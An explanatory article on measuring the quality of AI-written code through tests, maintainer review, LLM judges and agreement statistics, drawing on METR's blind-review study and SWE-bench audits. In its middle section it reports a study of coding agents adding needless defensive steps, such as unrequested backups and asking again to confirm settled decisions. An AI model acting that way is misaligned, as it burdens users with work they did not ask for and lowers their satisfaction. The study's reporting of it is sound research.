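# Learned graders and human review as measures of code quality and client satisfaction in AI-written software

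## What is being judged, and by whom?

Code quality refers to the properties that make a program useful to the people who run it and workable for the people who later change it. A computer can check some of these properties by running the program. Checking others requires reading the code, and a few become apparent only after months of use. Measuring code quality is an old problem in software engineering, and it has grown with the spread of AI coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands inside a software project. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a bottleneck in which models produce software in bulk but nobody has a reliable way to assess it at that scale.

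AI-written code is usually checked with automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. The main number in comparisons of coding agents is usually the test pass rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes a fixed set of tests. It doesn't show whether another programmer could follow the code or whether the client wanted it, so evaluators also ask people. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it takes. Because people are slow and expensive, evaluators also use learned graders, machine-learning models that score code in a person's place. An LLM judge is a language model that gives a verdict on code in words or as a score. A reward model learns from human choices to rate how good a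 response is with a single number.

### From a wish to a working feature

For example, a small wholesaler pays a contractor to maintain its ordering website. The office manager notices that the page listing orders has become slow and too long, and asks the contractor to fix it. At this point, nobody has written down what the office needs. The manager has some idea of it, and the rest is implicit in how the clerks use the page. They open it every morning to find the newest orders, but nobody mentions this because everybody in the office knows it.

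The contractor turns the request into a written task: "Add pagination to the orders page, 20 orders per page." Everyone who checks the work later will check it against that sentence, which doesn't mention the newest orders. Such gaps are common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, with 16,118 episodes in which the developer pushed back. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the request had left out something that mattered. In one example, also about pagination, the developer wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a list that keeps loading as the user scrolls.

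Suppose the contractor hands the task to an agent. The agent edits the code and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it is merged into the codebase. It contains a description and a diff, the line-by-line record of what changed. A reader can learn what the code is and what the agent claims about it, but not how the manager will react to the page.

The project's tests then run. One of them might create 45 orders, ask for page 2 and check that orders 21 to 40 come back. A pass is strong evidence that the code handles the cases in the test, and weaker evidence that it handles others. The result doesn't depend on how tidily the agent wrote the code.

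Google's book on its own engineering practice divides human review into three approvals, though one person often gives all three. A peer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that it belongs there. An engineer with certified "readability" in the programming language confirms that it follows the house style. Google also encourages reviewers to defer to the author's approach and to approve a change that improves the codebase even if it isn't perfect, so an approval there means roughly that the change is good enough to go in and doesn't grade its quality. Reviewers mostly read code, and it is hard to tell from a diff what a screen looks like, so Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells reviewers of a user-facing change to look for a picture of it, and to consider trying the change themselves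 if there is none.

A maintainer, someone with authority to accept or reject changes to the project, then merges or rejects the pull request. This leaves a clear record of the decision but often a much poorer record of the reasons. Code owners at Google consider, among other things, whether their team has the expertise to maintain the new code. That is a fair reason to reject a change, but it has little to do with how well the code is written. Maintainers also reject some pull requests that pass every test.

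The clerks first use the feature after the merge, and a programmer first has to build on it when the next request arrives. Their experience is the most direct evidence, but it comes last and is mixed up with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Researchers have only recently begun to record even the decision to keep or drop an agent's code. *SWE-chat* (2026) noted that no public dataset captured how developers steer and override agents and then commit or discard what the agents wrote. It set out to supply one, and Tang and colleagues cite its finding that 44% of agent-written code survives into the final commits (the saved changes to a project).

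### Four targets

People call software "good" on at least four grounds. Correctness is whether the code produces the results its specification calls for. Maintainability is how easily people can understand, correct and extend it later. Fitness for purpose is how well it meets the client's actual need, including the parts the client never stated. Client satisfaction is how content the client is with what they received.

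International standards make similar distinctions. ISO (2023), in its product quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, defines functional correctness as the capability to provide accurate results, and treats it as part of functional suitability, which covers "stated and implied needs". Maintainability is a separate characteristic, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a short guide to the standard, defines as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. In a companion standard, ISO/IEC 25019, ISO (2023) defines "quality-in-use" as how far a product meets its stakeholders' needs in a specified context, so the same program can have high quality-in-use in one office and low quality-in-use in another. One of its three characteristics, according to arc42's *ISO 25019*, is acceptability, or how favourably people respond to the product, which is close to satisfaction.

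A short example shows how the four come apart. Here are two ways to write the wholesaler's feature in the programming language Python.

```python
# Version A
PAGE_SIZE = 20

def orders_on_page(orders, page):
    start = (page - 1) * PAGE_SIZE
    return orders[start:start + PAGE_SIZE]

def page_count(orders):
    return (len(orders) + PAGE_SIZE - 1) // PAGE_SIZE


# Version B
def orders_on_page(orders, page):
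    result = []
    for i in range(len(orders)):
        if i >= page * 20 - 20 and i < page * 20:
            result.append(orders[i])
    return result

def page_count(orders):
    return (len(orders) + 19) // 20
```

The two versions are equally correct, since they return the same orders for every page number from 1 upwards and report the same number of pages. If the manager then asks for 50 orders per page, a programmer working on version A changes one number. In version B, the programmer has to change every 20 and also the 19, which makes the division round up. Someone who replaces the 20s but misses the 19 gets code that works for 100 orders but fails for 120, where it reports two pages instead of three and hides the last 20 orders.

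Neither version suits the clerks. If the site stores orders oldest first, today's orders are now on the last page. A manager who rarely opens the page may still be delighted that it loads quickly, and might resent a properly sorted version that arrived two weeks late.

Two 2026 studies measured the gap between correctness and maintainability on larger samples. *Needle in the Repo* pairs functional tests with structural checks that each look for a particular maintainability fault. Of 483 outcomes from AI coding systems, 64 (13.3%) passed all the functional tests but failed the structural check. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues tested maintainability by having an agent build on the code. They removed the bodies of functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that restored the original behaviour under the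 project's tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-on issue on the human version and the agent version. In the worst case, GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of larger professional tasks, the agent resolved 45.2% of the issues on human code and 32.0% on agent code. Most other pairings of model and benchmark showed a smaller gap, and in four of the sixteen the gap vanished or reversed. Because an agent did the follow-on work, the results may reflect difficulties that a person would not have.

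Correct code can also annoy the people who receive it. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 agent runs, all of which had completed their task and passed its tests. Half contained unnecessary defensive work, such as backups of easily regenerated files or a request to reconfirm a decision the user had already made. Developers would have accepted 38% of those runs without changes, compared with 78% of the others, and their satisfaction averaged 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85. The comparison is observational, so some of the difference may come from other faults that occur alongside excess caution.

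The complaints that Tang and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Only 17.8% of the episodes involved code that was logically or syntactically wrong, while 38.3% involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction. A language model assigned these labels, and the count covers only complaints that developers typed into the chat, so it omits cases where a developer deleted the code without commenting.

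The users in all of these studies are developers. ISO distinguishes the customer who receives the product, the direct user who interacts with it, and the developer who builds it. At the wholesaler, these are the manager's firm, the clerks and the contractor. A finding that developers like an agent's work is better evidence about the contractor's experience than about the orders page.

### From satisfaction to a score

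A proxy is a quantity that evaluators measure because the one they care about is slow, expensive or impossible to observe. A learned grader's score is the last in a chain of proxies for client satisfaction. Satisfaction arrives late and is hard to trace to one change, so evaluators measure an acceptance decision, such as a merge, instead. Maintainers will not consider thousands of pull requests for an experiment, so evaluators use a hired reviewer's rating in place of that decision. Ratings cost money, so evaluators replace them with a learned grader's score.

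Errors can enter at every link. Acceptance may depend on more than the code. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a live experiment, Copilot Arena, in which the delay before a code suggestion appeared affected whether developers accepted it. The paper's own acceptance measure tracks whether an agent fulfilled explicit requirements and is "not an observed human-satisfaction rating". At the next link, a hired reviewer doesn't have to deal with the consequences of a change, as the maintainer who merges it does, and He and colleagues note that tired evaluators lose concentration. At the last link, the grader has its own biases, including one listed by He and colleagues, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality.

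As a rough calculation, suppose each measure in the chain correlates at 0.8 with the one before it, which most people would call a good proxy, and the errors at the three links are unrelated. The grader's score then correlates with client satisfaction at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Related errors are harder to notice. If hired reviewers and the grader both give high scores to long, heavily commented code that the client's own programmers find tiresome, the grader's scores will match the reviewers' very well, and a study that compares only those two will make the grader look successful.

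### Grading formats and their errors

Pass/fail grading accepts or rejects each submission, while scored grading gives it a number. *SWE-Together* (2026), for instance, has a language model write a rubric (a list of criteria) for each task, gives each goal a weight, and adds up the weights of the goals the code meets, so half-finished work earns partial credit. Turning a score into a pass/fail verdict requires a cut-off, and choosing the cut-off is itself a judgement. In pairwise grading, the grader picks the better of two submissions, which ranks them but doesn't measure how good either one is.

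A pass/fail grader can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a submission that the grader accepts but the reference judgement rejects, and a false negative is the reverse. Both depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is a maintainer who objects to the stray 19 in version B, the tests produce a false positive when they pass that version, but if the reference is the written task, they make no error. Tests also produce false negatives. *SWE-Together* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of tasks from real projects, after finding that many remaining tasks had tests that rejected working solutions or required behaviour the task had not properly specified.

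Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out what such errors do to a comparison between systems. Let x be the true share of acceptable submissions, t the share of acceptable ones that the grader accepts, and f the share of unacceptable ones that it accepts by mistake. Then

measured acceptance rate = t × x + f × (1 − x).

Suppose a grader passes 90% of acceptable work (t = 0.9) and 30% of unacceptable work (f = 0.3). A system whose work is acceptable 50% of the time gets a measured rate of 60%, and one at 60% gets 66%. Both measured rates are too high, and the ten-point gap shrinks to six points because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f. This holds only if t and f are the same for both systems. If the grader is more lenient towards one system's style, it can rank the worse system higher.

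### Percent agreement and kappa

Often there is no settled reference to count errors against, only two reviewers who may disagree. Percent agreement is the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It flatters reviewers who approve nearly everything, since they will often coincide without looking at the code. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

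A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 80 of the same 100 patches and give the same verdict on 76 of them.

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A approves** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| **A rejects** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If each reviewer approved 80% of patches at random, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of patches and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68% (unrelated to the 68 in the table). Kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. It is so low because B approves 12 of the 20 patches that A rejects. Despite their 76% agreement, the two reviewers would give an evaluator quite different lists of bad patches.

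Kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when one verdict dominates. Had each reviewer approved half the patches and still agreed on 76%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.52. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses this "kappa paradox". Tang and colleagues gave it as their reason for reporting plain percent agreement, which was 0.78 between their two human annotators, but that figure alone doesn't show how much agreement to expect by chance. Reporting kappa, percent agreement and approval rates together avoids the problem. James also warns that the usual labels for kappa ranges, such as "moderate" or "substantial", rest on thresholds that not everyone accepts, and recommends reporting confidence intervals.

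Statistics related to kappa suit other study designs. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two reviewers, weighted kappa counts near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. Luo and colleagues report an alpha of 0.76 for a study in which each developer rated only some of the runs.

All of these measure consistency between raters. Collot and colleagues argue that when a trustworthy reference verdict exists, evaluators should compare the grader with that verdict and count its errors separately for good and bad items, rather than measure its agreement with another rater. Two reviewers who both work from the contractor's one-line task can agree on every patch without ever learning that the clerks wanted the newest orders first.

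## How often does code that passes its tests fail human review?

In the most careful study so far, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would merge AI-written patches that had already passed their tests. The maintainers rejected about six in ten. They also rejected about a third of the human-written patches they saw, all of which the same projects had previously merged. Some of the rejections therefore reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing more than bad code.

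### The experiment

METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent gets the text of a real issue, such as a bug report, and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent doesn't see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

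The reviewers were four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, plus 47 golden patches, the human-written changes that the projects had merged for these tasks. METR put each patch into a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state at the time, and didn't tell the reviewers where the patch came from. The blinding was imperfect, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a golden patch.

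For each patch, the reviewers either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient as they saw the same task several times with different models' patches.

In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, so only patches that passed could be approved. This saved the maintainers time, and it seemed safe because engineers had already screened the benchmark for tests that would fail a valid fix. METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had failed a valid patch. Those 31 came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. They are included in the 296 patches, and the other 265 had passed.

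### Adjusting for reviewers who reject good code

The maintainers approved 32 of the 47 golden patches, or about 68%, although the projects had once merged all of them. The next section covers the reasons. METR infers that some rejections of agents' patches are probably noise too, so it divides every approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers approve a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, which means they approve its patches half as often as the golden patches. Test pass rates need no adjustment because every golden patch passes the tests.

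Averaged over the five models, the test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the raw approval rate and 24.2 points higher than the adjusted one. Both gaps count tasks where the agent failed the tests, so neither is the share of test-passing code that reviewers reject, but they contain enough information to work it out. Call the average test pass rate T and the average raw approval rate M:

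T − M = 34.9 and T − M / 0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives M ≈ 22.7% and T ≈ 57.6%. The maintainers therefore approved about 22.7 / 57.6 = 39% of the patches that passed and rejected the other 61%. This is consistent with the trade publication LeadDev's report that between one-half and two-thirds were rejected, depending on the model. After the adjustment, the rejection share falls to 42%, which METR rounds to "roughly half" in its summary.

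The baseline is quite uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Maintainers approved 32 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. The raw 34% in the example, which was adjusted to 50%, would become 62% with a baseline of 55% and 42% with a baseline of 81%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty. For the five models together, the same range puts the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers approved 39% of golden patches, which is far below the interval, so the evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence about its size.

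The division also assumes that reviewers sometimes reject acceptable work but never accept unacceptable work. In the formula from the previous section, where t is the share of acceptable work that a grader accepts and f is the share of unacceptable work that it accepts, METR's method sets t = 0.68 and f = 0. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of unacceptable patches, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that the true share of acceptable patches was (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%.

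METR cautions against treating these results as a comparison of AI agents with human developers, because each agent had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work in response to feedback.

### Why the maintainers said no

Reviewers could reject a patch for three main reasons: it failed at its core function, because it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs; it broke other code; or the code was poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some rejected patches had faults of the first two kinds, which are not matters of taste, even though they had passed every test.

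The reasons for rejection varied by model. Many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and maintainers approved more of them, but they also found more core functional failures among the patches that passed. Claude Opus 4 gained few approvals over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it produced working patches with poor code quality on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed the tests about as often as the best of them.

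METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
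| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough. Most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate beyond them. It trusts only the broad finding that horizons are much longer when measured by tests than by maintainers' reviews.

The question goes back to a smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 of the pull requests and judged none mergeable as submitted. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, which makes this result less striking. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems,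 and one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on these tasks.

The 2026 study improved on this by using real maintainers, blind review, five models and a human baseline. Its changes were much smaller, averaging about 17 lines in the golden patches, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. Reviewers were also told to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. This favored the agents, because missing tests were the only fault shared by all four passing patches in the 2025 study.

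### Trends and limits

METR has only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. Adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Excluding GPT-5, which did not have the top score when it was released, reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend went in the opposite direction on scikit-learn. Five models are too few to tell whether approvals rose slowly or not at all after early 2025.

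The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person judged the patches for each of pytest and Sphinx, so pytest may have higher standards than the other projects or may just have had a stricter reviewer.

The experiment differed from ordinary code review. The maintainers worked without continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that a project normally runs on every pull request, and had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed their tests. More importantly, the agents couldn't respond to comments. On a real project, a maintainer who dislikes a function's name can ask the author to change it. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code.

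The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the percentages may be badly out of date. No published study seems to have repeated METR's blind review with 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026. It scores whether maintainers would merge an agent's pull request, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026).

### What blocks a merge on real projects

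Studies of real pull requests include the exchange between reviewers and authors that METR's experiment left out. Several use AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's selection of more popular projects were merged. This is much higher than the 39% approval rate in METR's experiment, but the work also differed. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

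Merge rates also vary a lot with the sample. Ehsani and colleagues report 59% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates a merge probability of 84.3% for Claude, using a statistical model that accounts for differences between projects.

Real projects often reject pull requests for reasons that have little to do with the code. Of 600 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined, 38% closed before any person had meaningfully engaged with them, 23% duplicated other work, and another 17% failed the project's build or tests. Reviewers identified a wrong or incomplete implementation in only about 6%.

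The share of technical failures was higher among bug fixes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) studied 326 bug-fix pull requests that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Test failures accounted for 18.1% and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15.3%.

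In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) limited their sample to pull requests with at least one human comment, but could still clearly attribute only 35.7% of 353 rejections to the agent. Workflow causes such as duplication or inactivity explained 31.2%, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. A merge also doesn't always mean that the agent's original code was acceptable. In 15.4% of the 364 merged pull requests they read, a reviewer had either given feedback that the agent acted on or committed corrections.

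Comparisons of merge rates between agents and people also need care, because people often merge their own work. In the five repositories covered by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 41% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 80% of people's. Someone other than the author merged 39% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's. Among pull requests that a reviewer had approved, 95% of agents' and 96% of people's were merged.

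Reviewers' comments give a better idea of which faults matter. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests by theme. The model's labels matched a human annotator's on about 79% of a test sample. The largest group of comments, 38.5%, concerned functional correctness, logic and features, followed by restructuring at 14%, documentation at 11.4% and style at 10.3%.

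Documentation was the main theme in 12.5% of accepted pull requests but only 6.4% of rejected ones. Security was the main theme more often in rejected pull requests (5.6%, against 3.1% of accepted ones), as were build and configuration problems (3.1% against 1.6%). Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers will put time into polishing a change once they believe its core logic is sound. If so, many of METR's code-quality rejections might have ended in a merge after one round of comments. The differences are small, though, and the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

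Some objections concern the contributor. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience. Respondents were willing to consider AI-written changes in principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing CI, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. In the sample behind *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), every pull request that reviewers rejected for being too large came from an agent, while lack of confidence in AI-generated code accounted for only 0.2% of rejections of agents' pull requests.

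Maintainers are less patient on projects that receive many unwanted contributions. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. Half of those closed without a merge were closed within about six hours. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases and in another 117 said only that the change looked AI-generated. They cited an incorrect fix in 64 cases and a build failure in 42. About 42% of the sample came from two projects. The sample contains only flagged pull requests, so it can't show how often maintainers dismiss good code this way.

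### When the tests are wrong

METR took the test results as given when it calculated all of its gaps, but tests can also fail good code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit that led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of these tasks.

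In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The original change behind a task from the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent gets a description of only one.

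The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark even if the 362 tasks outside the audit are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of some tasks, so high scores may partly reflect memorization.

This makes METR's one issue in 27 look less reassuring. Even if the sample were random, the result would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 19%. The agents failed the tests on roughly 42% of tasks. If maintainers would have approved 19% of those patches, the raw approval rate would rise by about 8 points and the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 12. The 61% rejection rate would not change, because it covers only patches that passed.

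OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had the opposite fault from the pylint example, with tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass them and then fail review on function. Human reviewers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and OpenAI's automated pipeline did so in 4.1%.

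Tests that agents write can be weak in the same way. *Merged, Not Measured* examined merged performance fixes and found that most came with tests that also passed on the old code, so the tests gave no evidence that the fixes had worked.

Faulty tests still affect scores for current models. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, repaired the tests for 63 of its tasks without changing the task descriptions. The share of Claude Opus 5.5's patches that passed was 38.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tests than on the originals, though the patches were the same. For a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the share rose from 15.2% to 31.0%. The effect on a typical benchmark would be smaller, because all 63 of these tasks had tests that needed repair.

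## How far do human reviewers agree with one another?

Two qualified reviews of the same change often reach different verdicts. METR's maintainers, for example, approved only 68% of the golden patches from their own projects. When several people judge the same work independently, their agreement ranges from little better than chance to nearly complete, depending on what they judge and how precisely the question is defined. Learned graders are usually checked against human verdicts, so if the reviewers disagree on a third of the items, a grader's measured accuracy depends heavily on whose verdicts count as correct.

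### Google's study of bug fixes

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) examined how consistently engineers judge whether a patch is valid, meaning that it fixes the underlying bug and would pass code review. The study used bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that monitor a running program for faults such as reading uninitialized memory. Every patch had already made the failing test pass.

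Shi and colleagues ran a pilot in which three of them judged 52 AI-generated patches for five bugs. For each bug, each rater read the bug report and the golden patch, wrote a rubric of what a valid fix must do, and marked every patch valid or invalid. Their verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.307. The raters disagreed about the bug's root cause, whether a patch could include unnecessary changes, and which requirements mattered beyond making the code work. Sometimes they had misunderstood the code.

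Each rater then also judged the patches using a colleague's rubric, which made it possible to compare the rubric's influence with the rater's.

| Who judged the 52 patches | Rubric | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters | Each used their own | 0.31 |
| One rater, twice | Their own and a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters | One that either of them had written | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new raters | One that the original three had agreed on | 0.66 |

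Two raters using the same rubric agreed with each other more than one rater's own judgments agreed across two rubrics. The rubric seems to have mattered more than the rater. However, no rater judged the patches twice with the same rubric, so some of the differences between a rater's two sets of judgments may be ordinary inconsistency.

For the last row, the original raters discussed their disagreements and agreed on a template with the bug's root cause, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. The new raters' 0.66 probably overstates how well this method works, because the people who wrote the agreed rubrics had already argued over the same 52 patches and knew which cases the rubrics needed to settle. In the main test, three raters used shared rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 bugs. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, and all three agreed on 81 patches,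 or 70%.

### The judge built on edited rubrics

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics for the main test from the bug description and the golden patch. One developer edited each draft and another checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed requirements that a correct fix didn't need to meet, and in 10 they loosened requirements that followed the golden patch so closely that other valid fixes would have failed.

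Gemini then judged the 115 patches using the edited rubrics. Its verdicts matched the human raters' consensus after discussion on 78% of patches, with a kappa of 0.57. On the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start, it matched them 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. It accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches but also 22 of the 71 invalid ones, so most of its errors were false positives. Its rejections were right 94% of the time, which makes it much better suited to rejecting patches than to approving them.

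The judge did poorly on the 34 patches that had divided the raters, so it would give a team little help with its hardest cases. The published counts imply that it judged about 19 of the 34 correctly, whereas rejecting every patch would have been correct for 25.

When the judge used the drafts without human edits, its accuracy fell to 70% and it accepted only 66% of valid patches. LLM judges are commonly given the golden patch instead of a rubric, and with that setup accuracy was 69%.

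The judge and the raters used the same rubrics, and the raters were authors of the study. The results therefore show that a model can apply a written standard roughly as these engineers do, but not that the standard is right. They cover only one company, one repair system and one model from 2025. Sanitizer bugs are also unusually well defined, because the sanitizer has already identified the fault.

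### Ratings of readability and style

Readability leaves more room for opinion. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, presented at *AI-SQE 2026*, a workshop at the software engineering conference ICSE, collected more than 2,400 ratings of AI-written code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift. Raters scored readability, modularity, style, understandability and effort, either unaided or with rubric-based feedback from an AI. The feedback raised Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely raters' scores rise and fall together, by up to 0.19, with the largest gains in Python and Swift. The study attributes the improvement to clearer guidelines and concludes that raters' judgements still differed in valuable ways.

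The second conclusion is hard to establish from these figures. If every rater sees feedback from the same AI, their scores will converge whether the feedback clarifies the criteria or just pulls everyone towards the AI's opinion. Cronbach's alpha also doesn't account for one rater being consistently harsher than another, and it tends to rise with the number of raters, so the gain isn't comparable with Google's kappas. With AI feedback, readability and understandability scores correlated at 0.85. The study counts this as coherence, but raters who formed one overall impression and entered it twice would produce the same result.

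Raters in older studies of code readability disagreed widely. In datasets that Buse and Weimer published in 2008 and Dorn in 2012, individual raters' scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the average score. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues found even weaker agreement when 390 programmers rated 120 Java snippets written by ChatGPT (*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, 2024). In a follow-up by Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues, ten developers at JetBrains agreed more closely (*Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, 2024). Their intraclass correlation was 0.78, which means that differences between snippets accounted for most of the variation in scores. The researchers suggest that the developers shared conventions because they worked on the same codebase, but also note that missing ratings may have affected the earlier result.

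Reviewers often disagreed openly in ordinary code review long before AI agents. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) studied four projects from the OpenStack and Qt communities, with records up to January 2018. Among patches with several review scores, 15% to 37% received both a positive and a negative score on the same revision. Reviewers could read the earlier discussion before they scored a patch, so the scores were not independent. Most of the disputed patches were eventually merged.

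More recent studies show that agreement varies with the property being rated. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts rated answers to questions about codebases, with an alpha of 0.84 for correctness but 0.32 for clarity. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a smaller gap in agreement on code summaries. For Java, alpha was 0.81 for whether the summary covered the right content and 0.58 for whether it was concise.

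Low agreement between human reviewers can change a study's result. *VeeReview* (2026), which compared pull requests from agents and people, had set a minimum kappa of 0.61 for its human raters, but they reached only 0.154. The difference between the agents' and people's pull requests ranged from +2 to −19 percentage points, depending on which set of human labels was used as the reference.

### Why reviewers disagree

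Some disagreement comes from inattention. In 15 of the 34 disputes at Google, a rater had overlooked or failed to apply a requirement in the rubric. Shorter sessions and asking raters for a separate answer on each requirement make this less likely. An evaluator can also measure inattention by giving a rater the same patch twice without telling them.

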